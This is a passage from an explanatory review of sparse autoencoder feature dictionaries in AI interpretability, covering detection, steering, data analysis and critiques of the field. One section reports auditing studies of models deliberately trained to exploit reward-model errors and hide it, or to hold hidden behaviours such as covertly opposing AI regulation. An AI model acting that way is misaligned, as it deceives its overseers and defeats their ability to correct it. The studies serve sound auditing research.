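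An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the comparison was too easy for the dictionaries. When they let dictionary classifiers use a whole prompt but limited the standard methods to its last token, the dictionaries' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when a standard method could also use the whole prompt.

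As at Google DeepMind, the dictionaries were better at exposing bad data. One entry seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences and, by majority vote, rated 25% of the labels as wrong. An ordinary classifier also led the researchers to suspect the labels, so the dictionary was not essential, but the entry was considerably more accurate than the classifier on the mislabelled sentences.

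### Steering a model towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary entries are useful for both detecting concepts and controlling a model. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing dictionary entries, so the dictionary supposedly had an entry for every concept.

In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing in the concept. A judge, itself a language model, gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the request (r) and writing fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

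score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A model that fluently praised the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the request would therefore score 0.

One of the simplest alternatives was the difference in means. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and use the result as the concept's direction. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

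| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Dictionary entry with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Dictionary entry chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Poor labels explain much of the failure at detection. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked the entry that best separated their examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that only counted words. But steering did not improve, so the entry that best detects a concept may not be the best one for producing it.

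Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed the steering result. They labelled entries in dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with the help of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They labelled an entry "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. For several of the sites, steering with these entries worked about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

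This shows that some entries have the effects their labels suggest. The researchers also filtered the entries by how much they measurably affected the model's output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable, because the researchers kept only the best 50 matches from each site, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from a published list. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept can't swap it for one that the dictionary handles well. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research.

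### Looking for a hidden objective

In all these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to find out what was wrong with a model.

The researchers built the fault into a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that imitates how human judges score answers. The researchers trained Claude on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this. It began to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

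Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model:

| Team | What it could use | Result | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, dictionaries | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, dictionaries | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | more than 70 |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which entries were active. One entry's example texts were the invented documents about reward models. Only one in 10,000 texts in the main body of training data was of this kind, so the researcher would have been very unlikely to find them by reading texts at random.

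Team 2 combined dictionaries with prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Team 3 used prefilling without dictionaries, starting the model's answers with a pretend private note about what not to mention. The continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a repeated fictional name led it to the documents.

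The completion times don't show that dictionaries made the work faster. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. The organisers split it after a member in New York solved the problem before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time taken by the quickest member of a larger group.

The training data seem to have mattered more than the dictionaries. Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data. The dictionaries were a good way to search the data, but not the only one. Marks and colleagues later tried semantic search, which finds documents whose meaning is close to a query. For some of the prompts that had worked with the dictionaries, it found the same documents, but for others the dictionaries did better.

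*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, was less favourable. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questioned each of these target models, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Dictionaries helped little with any type of target.

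Feature catalogues did help in one case. Some of the models subtly opposed AI regulation, and in one group of these the agent never discovered this through conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent reached the right hypothesis after seeing that dictionary entries for AI governance and regulation were active on unrelated prompts.

The agent had a harder job than the human teams with dictionaries. It had no training data to search, and its list of entries came from 50 fixed prompts, so it couldn't choose a revealing sentence as the Team 1 researcher had. In the study, agents also often failed to use good evidence, partly because they couldn't tell relevant entries from irrelevant ones.

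### Proposing hypotheses about data

Researchers can also use a dictionary to study the world, with the language model serving only as a reader of texts. Rajiv Movva and colleagues developed a method for this in 2025. Suppose a researcher has thousands of news headlines and knows how many people clicked on each. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a 2026 paper that extends the method, describes three steps:

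1. An autoencoder turns the vector for each headline into a short list of active entries.
2. A statistical model picks out the entries that best predict clicks.
3. A language model compares headlines that strongly activate an entry with headlines that don't, and puts the difference into words.

The result is a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The extended method also lets researchers account for other variables in the second step.

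Movva's team compared the method with asking a language model for hypotheses directly and with older techniques based on topics or short phrases. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and that human raters found them more helpful. It also did better than the same procedure without the autoencoder, the most important comparison here. Movva co-wrote the paper, so its assessment is not independent.

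The method can work with an unreliable dictionary because once someone has the hypothesis about protests, they can label the headlines directly and test it without using the entry again. An entry that misses half of all protest headlines would be a poor protest detector, but it can still lead someone to the hypothesis. The test needs new headlines because some entries will match the clicks by chance, just as some entries in Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries matched concepts.

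Peng, Movva and colleagues also describe uses closer to AI safety. One study looked for features of chatbot answers that predicted people's preferences in training data. It found that the data often favoured toxic answers and disfavoured ones that stressed environmental sustainability. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries to compare chatbots and found that Grok-4 asked users for further context much more often than GPT-5 did.

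Dictionaries can also help researchers form hypotheses about how a model itself works. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to examine how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". An entry for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

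### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues propose that dictionaries are weaker for acting on known concepts and stronger for discovering unknown ones. *AxBench* tested whether methods could detect or produce a given concept, while the headline study looked for a concept that would answer a question. An unknown concept in this sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher doesn't know in advance that it is the answer.

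This explains most of the results well. A person with labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe for exactly that concept, while the autoencoder has to use its limited space to describe everything. But nobody can train a probe for a question-mark problem they haven't noticed.

The distinction doesn't show that dictionaries are the best tool for discovery. In the auditing game, other methods also uncovered the hidden objective, and in *AuditBench* they succeeded much more often than dictionaries did. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't treat the distinction as strict, and cite cases in which dictionaries worked well on known concepts.

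Marks thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and sees more value in cases where people know which concept they want but have no data that isolate it. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell nurses from professors, using examples in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. No one could tell from these examples whether the classifier relies on occupation or gender. With a dictionary of the classifier's features, a person could read the labels and remove the features about gender.

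Marks and others had shown this on a similar task, but the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. Another participant in the exchange doubted that the problem would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability. The argument is reasonable, but it still lacks an example in which the simple methods fail.

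Scientists use brain atlases much as people have successfully used feature dictionaries. Researchers studying ageing in mice used an atlas to find which cell types had changed, and others use atlases to find ways to target a single cell type. They don't expect the atlas to explain the change or predict what will happen when they alter the cells.

A feature dictionary is less valuable as a reference work than a cell atlas, for two reasons. Laboratories can match their own cells to a shared atlas, but a dictionary describes one model, and another training run may produce different entries. Researchers also have easier alternatives to a dictionary, since they can ask a language model questions, prompt it to behave differently or train a probe in minutes. Biologists lack such easy alternatives to an atlas when they want to know, for example, which of a mouse's cells have aged.

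### Is the whole approach misguided?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think these disappointments were predictable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that language models are complex systems whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. They say AI researchers shouldn't try to explain a model from its neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule.

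Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, a ratio of more than a billion to one. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller.

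This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model, and against trying to prove a model safe by listing its features, but it is much weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time. The model that planned its rhyme has billions of weights, but the explanation that it chose the rhyming word before starting the line is short, informative and supported by experiment.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, including a case in which researchers spent months finding the units that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task. Those units performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That goes too far, since researchers have used dictionaries to find faults in datasets, but they are right that few results have beaten simpler methods.

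Some researchers instead recommend representation engineering, which starts from high-level concepts and finds the patterns of activity that represent them. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In *AxBench*, the difference in means, which works this way, beat dictionary entries at both detection and steering. But linear artificial tomography, a method from the original work on representation engineering, scored 0.127 for steering, below the dictionary's 0.165. Prompting beat them both by a wide margin.

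*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, calls the turn against dictionaries an overcorrection. It argues that many entries are interpretable and that better training methods may fix many of the faults. It also describes a way to work with an incomplete dictionary, in which researchers add a unit to the circuit that contains everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the circuit works without this unit, the dictionary has probably captured what matters for the behaviour they are studying; otherwise, they know their explanation is missing something.

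This is a good answer to the complaint that dictionaries are inaccurate, because it lets researchers check whether the inaccuracy matters in a given case. The essay's author also hopes for better dictionaries, but that hope is harder to assess. The author admits that sparse autoencoders had not helped their own research, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across eight designs released over about a year.

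Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, and that feature dictionaries can provide it. Marks agrees that people who were counting on a complete and accurate list of features have good reason to lower their expectations.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models in favour of work that it can test on practical tasks. Google DeepMind was still publishing dictionaries for other researchers to use, and released Gemma Scope 2 the same month the paper appeared.
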